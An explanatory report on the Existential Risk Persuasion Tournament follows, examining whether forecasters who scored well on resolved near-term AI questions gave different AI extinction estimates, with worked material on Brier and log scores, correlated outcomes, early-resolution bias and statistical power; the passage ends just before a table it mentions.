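# Do forecasters who are accurate on near-term AI questions give different estimates of AI extinction risk?

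## The question, the forecasters and the terms

Forecasters disagree widely about the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then. Some of the same people have also forecast nearer events, such as how well AI systems would do on a mathematics benchmark by 2024, and many of those questions have now resolved, meaning that the outcome is known. One indirect way to compare the forecasters is to score them on the resolved AI questions, then see whether those who did well give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than those who did badly.

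Before anyone tried to answer this question, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The main attempt to address both problems is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. Its questions reached from about two years ahead to the end of the century, so FRI could later score the short-term forecasts of the same people who gave their views on extinction. FRI (2025) wrote in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that short-term skill would ideally indicate whose long-term judgments to rely on, but its own first check found no consistent link.

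### Who took part, and how

The XPT had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them domain experts. (FRI's post on the AI results, which Hadshar co-wrote, has these two numbers the other way round. But the table in the same post lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI risk questions, so the larger number has to be theirs.)

A superforecaster is someone with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team recruited thousands of online volunteers and gave the name to the top 2% each year. They earned it mostly on short-run geopolitical questions, such as who would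 win a foreign election, what gold would cost or whether protests would break out in a country, and very few of the questions concerned AI.

The domain experts worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear war or climate change, in universities, companies or think tanks. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, explained how FRI recruited them in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024. FRI wrote to people it knew of and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and FRI's assistants sorted them into experts and others. Karger calls this a convenience sample, so "the experts" here means some experts who were willing to spend four months on the tournament. Most discussions of the tournament compare domain experts with superforecasters.

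Participants forecast in four stages. They began alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put them in teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the risk areas, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next, it merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team reviewed other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants wrote out their reasons throughout, producing more than five million words by Karger's count.

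Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, with deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. Some answered all of them.

For the short-run questions, FRI set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they actually believe. It also gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Accuracy bonuses would do little to motivate forecasts about 2100, since few people will work harder today for ten dollars at the end of the century. So on the long-run questions FRI paid participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also asked for participants' own estimates but paid nothing for them,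 and the headline extinction figures are these unpaid estimates. Readers can easily miss this, because Hadshar lists reciprocal scoring as a reason to regard the XPT's long-run forecasts as incentivised.

### The risk estimates

FRI spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from a nuisance to the end of the species. In the XPT, AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000. An AI catastrophe means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. A person's extinction estimate or catastrophe estimate is the probability they gave to one of these events by a stated date, usually 2100. Hadshar gives these medians:

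| Event and camp | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The expert rows cover only the AI specialists, about 30 people, so the medians could shift a good deal if a few of them changed their forecasts. The XPT's median forecasts for extinction by 2100 from any cause were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). These figures are sometimes mistakenly cited as the XPT's estimates of AI risk.

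Experts and superforecasters gave practically the same estimate, about 0.004% by 2100, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, where they had a long natural record to start from. They differed by a factor of about seven on nuclear war (0.5% for experts against 0.07% for superforecasters) and by a factor of about eight on AI. The agreement on natural causes suggests that experts are not simply more pessimistic in general or worse with small probabilities, which Karger had thought possible before the tournament.

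Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views despite months of argument. Ideal reasoners who share their evidence should end up closer together. Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the embarrassment of being proved wrong is further away.

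The median extinction estimates for 2100 still fell, from 0.5% in the private first round to 0.38% at the end among superforecasters, and from 6% to 3% among AI experts. Karger is reluctant to attribute this to persuasion, since news about AI may also have changed people's minds. Many experts had also dropped out by the end. A reader of FRI's announcement quotes dropout rates from the full report of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, although Karger's impression is that those who left would not have changed their minds much anyway.

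### Log-odds, medians and means

When the experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%, the gap between them and the superforecasters roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6. The ratio shrank less, with the experts' figure going from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times. Karger thinks the right measure depends on the use. Someone multiplying the probability by the damage a disaster would do should care about ratios, because the experts' figure gives an answer eight times larger. Percentage points are more useful for keeping a risk below a fixed ceiling, such as 5%.

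For comparing extinction estimates with accuracy, a common choice is log-odds. Take a probability p, divide it by 1 − p to get the odds, and take the logarithm:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.91 and 1% has −4.60, a difference of 2.31. The same step of 0.9 percentage points from 50% to 50.9% raises the log-odds by only 0.04. This matches how most people would think about it, since a forecaster at 1% thinks extinction ten times as likely as one at 0.1%, while forecasters at 50% and 50.9% agree for any practical purpose. For small probabilities, a difference in log-odds is very nearly the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. In log-odds, the gap between the camps shrank by less than a fifth over the tournament, from 2.54 to 2.09.

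The log-odds scale is weak for the very lowest answers. Log-odds are undefined for an answer of exactly zero, which some XPT participants gave. People also may not mean much by the difference between one tiny number and another. FRI asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then showed the same people a list of rare events with their known probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. That is a drop of more than 13 in log-odds, over six times the final gap between superforecasters and experts, even though FRI had given them no new argument about AI. Some of the drop was probably anchoring, since several respondents picked the lowest remaining number when FRI removed the rarest events from the list. As of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not tried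 this on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and may well give steadier answers. Still, the difference between answers of 0.001% and 0.01% should be given less weight than its size in log-odds suggests.

Estimates of extinction are also heavily skewed, with most answers near zero and a few very high, so valid summaries of the same group can differ widely. For example, suppose five hypothetical forecasters answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 40%. The median, or middle answer, is 0.4%. The mean is 8.7%, nearly all of it from the 40% answer. If that answer rises to 80%, the mean rises to 16.7% and the median doesn't change. Averaging the five original answers as log-odds and converting back gives about 0.6%, close to the median, but this method is sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest answer drops from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the result falls to about 0.24%, while the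 ordinary mean hardly changes.

The XPT answers on AI extinction are lopsided, with a mean well above the median. FRI reports medians, which is sensible if the aim is to describe a typical participant, but this hides the minority who think extinction quite likely. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so half of them gave a higher number, and some gave a much higher one.

### Three questions that people run together

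Before any of the short-run questions had resolved, FRI could use reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict other participants' answers, as a stand-in for accuracy. People with better scores gave lower risk estimates, and this held within both camps. The median extinction estimate for 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, though that was only five people. There is some evidence for reciprocal scoring. Karger described an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in which those paid to predict superforecasters' answers forecast about as well as those paid for being right, and both groups beat people who got no reward. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters owed their advantage in the XPT to predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members have discussed forecasts with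 one another for years. The two camps were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Since a forecaster can predict peers' answers well and still be wrong about AI, scores on resolved questions are a better test because they depend on what happened.

Even with such scores in hand, it matters what one asks of them. Much of the commentary slides between three questions.

- Which camp was more accurate?
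- Do accurate individuals give different extinction estimates from inaccurate ones?
- Should accuracy on near-term questions earn someone trust about extinction?

A difference between two groups of forecasters does not show how accuracy relates to worry among individuals. In the XPT, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, and the experts gave the higher extinction estimates. That could be true even if the most accurate forecasters within each group were the least worried, so it does not establish that people who understand AI better are more worried. Two groups with equal average scores could also each contain a strong link between accuracy and worry that would not appear in the averages. Answering the question requires a score and an extinction estimate for every person, compared both within and across the groups.

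A correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates would not settle whether accurate forecasters deserve more trust on extinction. If the most accurate people were also the most worried, they might have seen something about AI that the others missed, or they might know a lot about benchmark scores but no more than anyone else about how governments and companies will handle dangerous systems in 2070. A finding of no correlation would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that skill makes no difference to views on extinction or that the short-run questions were a poor test of the relevant skill. In 2024, before the scores existed, Karger told Rodriguez that it was "completely wishful thinking" to suppose two years of results would show who was right, and predicted that it would be unclear whether the more accurate people were more concerned. He still thought the data worth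 having, and left it to each reader to decide how far to update on them.

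## Choosing the resolved AI questions and scoring each forecaster

Scoring forecasters' accuracy requires deciding which questions to count, how to compare hard questions with easy ones, and how to treat skipped questions. Only a few AI questions have resolved, so these decisions can change who looks accurate.

### Yes-or-no questions

The most common measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

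Brier score = (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

A perfect log score is also zero, but worse forecasts get more and more negative scores, with no floor.

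Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The derivative of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = q.

For an example, take the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025. Domain experts in the XPT had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Treated as answers to a yes-or-no question, the two forecasts score as follows:

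| Forecast | Brier, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | −2.45 | −0.09 |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | −3.77 | −0.02 |

Both camps did very badly on the Brier score, with the experts only 0.12 ahead. On the log score the experts are 1.32 ahead, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts (8.6/2.3, or about 3.7). The log score therefore preserves the ratio between two small probabilities, which barely affects the Brier score. That makes the log score attractive for a comparison that will end with extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%. However, a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens gives a log score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Scorers usually replace 0% with some small number, and the number they pick can change the score a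 lot.

An average Brier score means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public into a crowd prediction, reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI. Critics had called the performance close to chance, since always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Metaculus replied that its predictions clearly beat naive baselines. A score of 0.207 could be excellent if the outcomes were almost unpredictable, but poor if the answers were obvious.

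### Numbers and dates

For most of the relevant AI questions, FRI asked for a quantity or a year. Forecasters answer these with a range of values, for example a median and a 95th percentile (the value they think the outcome has only a 5% chance of exceeding).

A simple check is to see where each outcome fell within the forecaster's predicted range. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, did this with his own forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). In July 2022 he had predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach a year later on two benchmarks, MATH (problems from school mathematics contests) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects). The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Two results are too few to show much, but over many questions a well-calibrated forecaster's outcomes should be spread evenly between the 0th and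 100th percentiles. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, applied this test to a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. The outcomes were spread evenly, with no sign that the crowd expected progress to be too slow or too fast.

This check can't tell a sharp forecaster from a vague one, because very wide ranges can also be well calibrated. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes both into account. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, and let y be the actual result. Then

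CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the result was x or lower and 0 otherwise. In effect the formula turns one numerical question into a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold ("will the score be 60% or lower?", "61% or lower?") and adds up the Brier scores. If a forecaster names a single number with complete certainty, the CRPS is just the distance between that number and the result.

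When forecasters gave only a few percentiles, each can be scored separately. If a forecaster's value for percentile τ is v and the result is y, the penalty is τ(y − v) when y is above v and (1 − τ)(v − y) when y is below v. In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. By June 2023, according to Steinhardt, the record was already 69.6%, or 14.6 points higher. A record can't go down, so the penalty is at least 0.95 × 14.6, or 13.9. For a result 14.6 points below 55%, the penalty would have been only 0.05 × 14.6, or 0.7. This asymmetry is right for a 95th percentile because the outcome should fall below it 19 times out of 20.

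CRPS is measured in the units of the question, such as percentage points for a benchmark or dollars for a spending question, so scores are hard to compare across numerical questions. Log scores are hard to compare between numerical and yes-or-no questions, because the score on a numerical question uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the outcome, which can exceed 1. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* gives average log scores for an older set of 34 resolved AI questions, 1.766 on the 11 numerical ones and 0.246 on the 23 yes-or-no ones. This difference does not show that people were seven times better at the numerical questions.

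### Comparing people who answered different questions

Researchers usually correct for differences in units and difficulty between questions by comparing each person with everyone else on the same question. They subtract the question's average score from the person's score, divide by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores varied), and flip the sign if needed so that higher is better. They then average the results over all the questions the person answered.

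Suppose Anna gets a Brier score of 0.40 on a hard question where the average was 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.20, so she is one standard deviation better than average. Ben gets 0.07 on an easy question where the average was 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.04, so he is half a standard deviation worse than average. Compared with others on the same question, Anna did better than Ben, even though her raw score is much worse. FRI also reports the XPT's accuracy results in standard deviations. Standardised scores only compare forecasters with each other, so if everyone was badly wrong about AI, the least wrong person still gets a high score.

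Anna and Ben might also have faced different competition. If Anna's question attracted mostly weak forecasters, being above average on it was easy. A more careful method estimates every question's difficulty and every forecaster's skill at the same time, using the people who answered both questions to link the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) adjusts for difficulty when it ranks AI systems as forecasters. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an adjustment that penalizes a bad forecast less on a hard question and rewards a good forecast less on an easy one, so that FRI can compare two forecasters who share no questions. Such a comparison works if enough other forecasters answered questions from both sets, and if people didn't choose questions they knew they had an edge on.

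In the XPT, people were free to answer questions beyond their random subset. Gaps from the random assignment do little harm beyond adding noise, but the voluntary answers probably come from people who felt they knew something about the question. A skipped question can be left out of the person's average or filled in with the group's median forecast. Filling in the median pulls people who skipped a lot towards the middle.

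Neither way of handling a skipped question would have been fair to one XPT participant, who commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew how GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, had scored. They would almost certainly have beaten everyone else on the question. Leaving the question out gives them no credit for what they knew, and filling in the group's median would score them on a bad forecast they never made. People with inside knowledge of AI labs may also have unusual views on extinction, so missing forecasts like this one could affect the correlation as well as the score.

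The scorer also has to choose which version of each forecast to use. XPT participants submitted their first forecasts around July 2022 and their last around October. In between, many of them learned about Minerva, a Google model that had raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50% at the end of June. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters' first-stage forecasts were so low because they had missed it, and that some experts may have done better just because they heard about it in time. A first-stage score therefore partly measures who had heard about Minerva. A final-stage score is fairer in this respect, but by then participants had spent months reading one another's arguments, so it is harder to tell whose skill the score reflects.

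### The XPT's four AI outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons. In its summary FRI singles out four AI outcomes. Besides MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad, they include QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The camps gave these probabilities to what happened:

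| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their separate probabilities, which is about 1 in 500 using the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters'. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, so a reader who began with no preference between the two sets of forecasts would now think the experts' set 65 times as credible.

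Both camps expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The experts were less wrong, but still far off. A forecaster who had given each of the four outcomes a 60% chance would have put the chance of all four at about 13%, and would have beaten the experts by roughly the same 65 to 1.

The four outcomes were also far from independent, because they all depended on how fast AI was improving, particularly language models. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote afterwards that many of the others suspected recent progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before. Someone who believed that would have given low forecasts on all four questions, so a single mistake would have counted four times.

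Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n measurements each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent measurements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent measurements that would carry as much information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With four outcomes and a correlation of 0.7, the effective number of outcomes is 4/3.1, or about 1.3. The typical ratio for a single outcome is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, and 2.8 to the power of 1.3 is about 4. The evidence therefore falls from 65:1 to about 4:1, which would move someone who started at 50% to about 80% in favour of the experts' forecasts.

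The 0.7 is only an illustration. Nobody can estimate the correlation from four outcomes that all came in high. But the exact value matters less than whether there is a substantial correlation at all:

| Assumed correlation ρ | Effective number of questions | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3 to 1 |

Even these ratios probably overstate the experts' relative accuracy somewhat. Nobody gives a 21.4% chance to one exact benchmark score, so the figure must cover a range, most naturally that score or higher. The experts expected faster progress, and a camp that does so will usually give that range a larger probability than the other camp does, whatever the score turns out to be.

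Two forecasters might give bell-shaped forecasts with a standard deviation of 10 points, one centred on 70 and the other on 80. If the result is 60, the first forecaster was closer, and their curve is about 4.5 times as high at that point. Yet the first forecaster gave "60 or higher" an 84% chance and the second gave it 98%, which makes the second look slightly better. If the result is 90, the second forecaster's curve is about 4.5 times as high, but their chance of "90 or higher" is about 7 times the first's (15.9% against 2.3%), which exaggerates their advantage. The XPT outcomes resemble the second case because they were higher than most people in both camps expected. The experts' forecasts were therefore better, but by less than the ratios in the table suggest.

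The same correlation makes individual scores harder to interpret. If the four AI questions provide little more information than one would, a person's score on them mostly reflects how fast they thought in 2022 that AI would improve. Anyone who expected fast progress would score well, including enthusiasts who understood nothing about AI. FRI also assigned the shorter-run questions at random, so some participants may have answered only two or three of the four.

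### Slow forecasts can fail first

Readers of the XPT's results soon pointed out another reason for caution: predictions of slow AI progress tend to fail earlier than predictions of fast progress. Suppose one person expects a milestone in 2028 and another expects it in 2045. If it arrives in 2025, the second person is already off by 20 years. If it hasn't arrived by 2025, neither has been proved wrong, and the first can't be until after 2028. Anyone who checks early will therefore find more failures among the people who expected slow progress, even if those people turn out to be right on the whole.

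An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An optimist gives each of ten milestones a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and a pessimist gives each a 20% chance. Two of the ten happen, exactly as many as the pessimist expected. If only those two are scored, the optimist looks more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.16 against the pessimist's 0.64. Scoring all ten reverses the ranking, with 0.32 for the optimist and 0.16 for the pessimist.

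So the bias depends on how the organisers wrote the question. If they asked for a value on a fixed date, the question resolves on that date whether progress was fast or slow, and forecasts that were too high or too low can be shown wrong at the same time. In 2021, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of this kind from Hypermind, another forecasting platform, for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* explains that Metaculus later ran its own version for the remaining years because the 2022 result of 67.5% had fallen well outside the Hypermind forecasters' intervals. The XPT's questions on MATH and MMLU also asked for values on fixed dates, in 2024 and 2030.

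The same problem arises if someone judges a fixed-date question before its date. A record score can only go up, so results a year early can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. In 2023, before the 2024 results were known, Steinhardt compared the XPT camps by using newer Metaculus forecasts to estimate the chance that the results would exceed each camp's 95th percentile. That chance should be 5%. Metaculus put it at about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the experts. This was a sensible use of the evidence he had, but it could detect forecasts that were too low much more easily than forecasts that were too high. That objection no longer applied to the benchmarks once 2024 had passed and FRI had scored the actual results.

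The early-resolution bias still applies to the Olympiad question, because FRI asked for the year in which AI would win gold. If no system had won gold by 2025, the question would have stayed open and wouldn't have counted against the people who expected gold by then. The simplest test of the bias is to leave this question out. The other three outcomes then favour the experts by about 17 to 1 if they are treated as independent, and by about 3 to 1 with a correlation of 0.7. The bias is therefore a good reason to distrust the 65 to 1 figure, but it makes little difference to the more realistic figure that allows for correlation. Forecasters can also be lucky on questions with a fixed date, because AI progress may just have been unusually fast in the first years of the forecast. FRI's next round of scores, in 2030, will help show whether it was.

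A question about which year AI will reach a milestone also doesn't measure how far systems go past it. The 2025 systems that won gold all failed the sixth and last problem, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, and a year later several systems had perfect scores. Two forecasters who answered 2025 would get the same score, even if one expected AI to barely win gold and then stall and the other expected perfect marks the following summer.

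### What the questions are about

Most of the AI questions that have resolved concern benchmarks. Organisers like them because the answer is a number anyone can look up, but that number can depend on a single paper. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya 2023) describes how Hypermind's forecasters predicted about 13% on MATH for June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The result was 50%, because the Minerva paper came out one day before the deadline. If Google had published it two days later, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic even though they had underestimated what was possible.

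A forecaster's score also depends on the question's rules. A reader commented under Steinhardt's post that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH using a tool that let it run code. Another commenter objected that the original question ruled out calculators, and that code makes many contest problems much easier. A forecast of 85% would be less than a point too high if running code is allowed, and 15 points too high if it isn't.

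The choice of benchmark can also reverse the direction of the error. In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts that Ajeya describes, AI researchers were too optimistic about games and robotics and too pessimistic about language. For example, they expected AI to write simple sorting programs around 2026, but it did so in 2021. Sceptics would therefore have scored better if only robotics questions were used, and enthusiasts if only language questions were. In a more recent survey of forecasts for 2025, the median was almost exactly right on a set of very hard mathematics problems but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

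The question about AI spending is less sensitive to the date of one paper. FRI asked XPT participants how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of $60 million among experts of all kinds and $35 million among superforecasters. The research group Epoch AI estimated that a company had already spent $60 million, more than the superforecasters forecast for 2024. This again favours the experts, who look clearly better on the level of spending. Both groups look similarly poor on its growth. The experts' forecasts implied growth of about 6% to 20% a year and the superforecasters' about 6% to 11%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%.

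The choice between early and late forecasts matters here too. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Ajeya's post, noted from FRI's full report that the experts began with much higher spending forecasts and lowered them after discussion. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. Some participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, or that companies were cutting back. Finnveden thought the experts' first forecasts were already too low and their revised ones were much worse. Scoring only the final forecasts would therefore penalize the experts for revising their estimates in response to the discussion.

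Unlike benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue has no ceiling, so the scale used to measure errors can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose one person predicts revenue of $10 billion, another predicts $50 billion, and the true figure is $30 billion. Both are off by $20 billion, so they tie if errors are measured in dollars. On a logarithmic scale the second person does much better, because $50 billion is too high by a factor of 1.7, while $10 billion is too low by a factor of 3. The logarithmic scale makes more sense for something that grows by multiplication, but it tends to favor people who expected fast growth.

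Questions about adoption, such as the share of companies that use AI for some task, test a different kind of knowledge. Adoption depends on budgets, regulation and habit as well as on what the systems can do, so a forecaster can be right about benchmarks and wrong about use. The XPT's climate questions were also about whether a promising technology would spread and get cheaper. According to FRI, a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. Both groups were too optimistic on both questions, and the experts more so. Expecting technology to advance quickly made forecasts more accurate on the AI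 questions but less accurate on these climate questions.

Incident questions, such as whether an AI system will cause a certain number of deaths by a given year, are the closest in subject to extinction, but they are also the slowest way to tell good forecasters from bad. Suppose each incident has a true chance of 5%, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 1%. The forecaster who said 1% scores very slightly better when nothing happens, which is most of the time, and much worse when an incident occurs, about one time in twenty. On average, it would take more than 70 independent questions to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of the forecaster who said 5%. With ten questions, the most likely result is no incidents at all, and the people least worried about AI would get the best scores even if their probabilities were too low.

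Either choice of questions therefore has drawbacks. The four AI outcomes are on the right subject, but they provide little more information than one independent question would, and they favor forecasters who were bullish about AI. All 38 resolved questions together provide more information and partly offset the advantage of being optimistic about technology in general, but forecasters can score well on them by knowing about hydrogen and carbon capture. FRI used the larger set when it compared accuracy with views on existential risk.

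## Correlating accuracy with risk estimates in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the comparison in September 2025 and found no link between accuracy and risk estimates. It scored participants' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved, then correlated the scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Here a positive one would mean that more accurate forecasters tended to give higher risk estimates, and a negative one that they tended to give lower estimates. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that all the coefficients were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

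FRI also sorted the participants by accuracy into four equal groups, or quartiles, and plotted the median risk estimate in each. This can reveal patterns that a correlation misses. For example, if the most and least accurate forecasters were both worried and the people in the middle weren't, the correlation would be about zero even though accuracy and worry were related. FRI saw no consistent pattern across the quartiles either.

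FRI bootstrapped a 95% interval around each median. It drew a new sample of the same size from the people in the quartile, allowing repeats, took that sample's median, and repeated this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of those medians. FRI's summary describes the coefficients only in words and shows the quartile medians only in a chart, but the precision of such medians can be roughly estimated. With 169 participants, each quartile has about 42 people. If one standard deviation in their extinction estimates is a factor of ten, which is a guess but a reasonable one for answers that range from zero to very high, the 95% interval runs from the median divided by about 2.4 to the median multiplied by about 2.4. A median of 0.5% would have an interval from 0.2% to 1.2%, and two quartiles' medians would have to differ by a factor of about 3.4 for the difference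 to be significant.

### How much the participants differed in accuracy

The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference wasn't significant. The correlation depends on differences between individuals, which can be much larger, even within a group. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. Since the experts did better on the four AI outcomes, they must have done worse than superforecasters on other subjects, and hydrogen and carbon capture are obvious candidates.

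FRI also scored a sample of educated members of the public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the 3rd percentile, so the score does measure something real. The public also provides a crude check on the main result. The members of the public whom FRI surveyed about extinction gave a median of 2% for AI, between the superforecasters and the AI experts, so the group with by far the worst accuracy was in the middle on risk. This is weak evidence, though, because the public's answer fell a long way when FRI showed people a list of rare events.

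Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that assumes the current trend continues. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was still only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

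Taking the median improved accuracy, which suggests that much of the difference between forecasters on a given question was error that cancels out across a group. Some of that error may come from lasting differences in skill, but some is bound to be luck, which makes a correlation between accuracy and risk estimates harder to find.

### How large a correlation the data could miss

Even without any luck in the scores, a sample of 169 people leaves some uncertainty. For a true correlation of zero, the correlation in a sample of n people will fall 95% of the time within about

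± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

of zero, which for 169 people is ±0.15. If FRI had found a correlation of exactly zero, the true one could still plausibly be anywhere between −0.15 and 0.15.

The range is wider for smaller groups. The dropout rates that FRI's reader quoted imply that about 111 people finished the tournament, and a comparison limited to them would have a range of ±0.19. The range would be ±0.21 for the 88 superforecasters who answered the AI risk questions and ±0.38 for the 29 AI experts, so a test among AI experts alone could miss a weak or moderate relationship.

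Even a correlation of 0.15 can go with a noticeable difference in risk estimates. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the top quartile scores 2.54 standard deviations above the average person in the bottom one. Multiplying by 0.15 gives a difference of 0.38 standard deviations in their extinction estimates. If one standard deviation is again a factor of ten, the estimates differ by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4. So the most accurate quarter could be giving estimates more than twice as high as the least accurate quarter, or less than half as high, and a study of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

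Luck makes this worse. A forecaster's score on a few dozen questions is partly skill and partly chance. Statisticians call the share of the variation that isn't chance the reliability of the score. A score with a reliability of 1 would rank people the same way on any fresh set of similar questions, and a score with a reliability of 0 would be pure noise. Extinction estimates are noisy too, since someone who writes 0.1% one week might well write 0.3% the next. Noise in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

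observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of estimates)

Suppose the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.3 and the extinction estimates a reliability of 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, not measured from the XPT. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would then appear as about 0.15, because it is multiplied by the square root of 0.3 × 0.8, which is 0.49. In the table, the reliability of the estimates stays at 0.8 and the reliability of the accuracy scores varies, again for 169 people.

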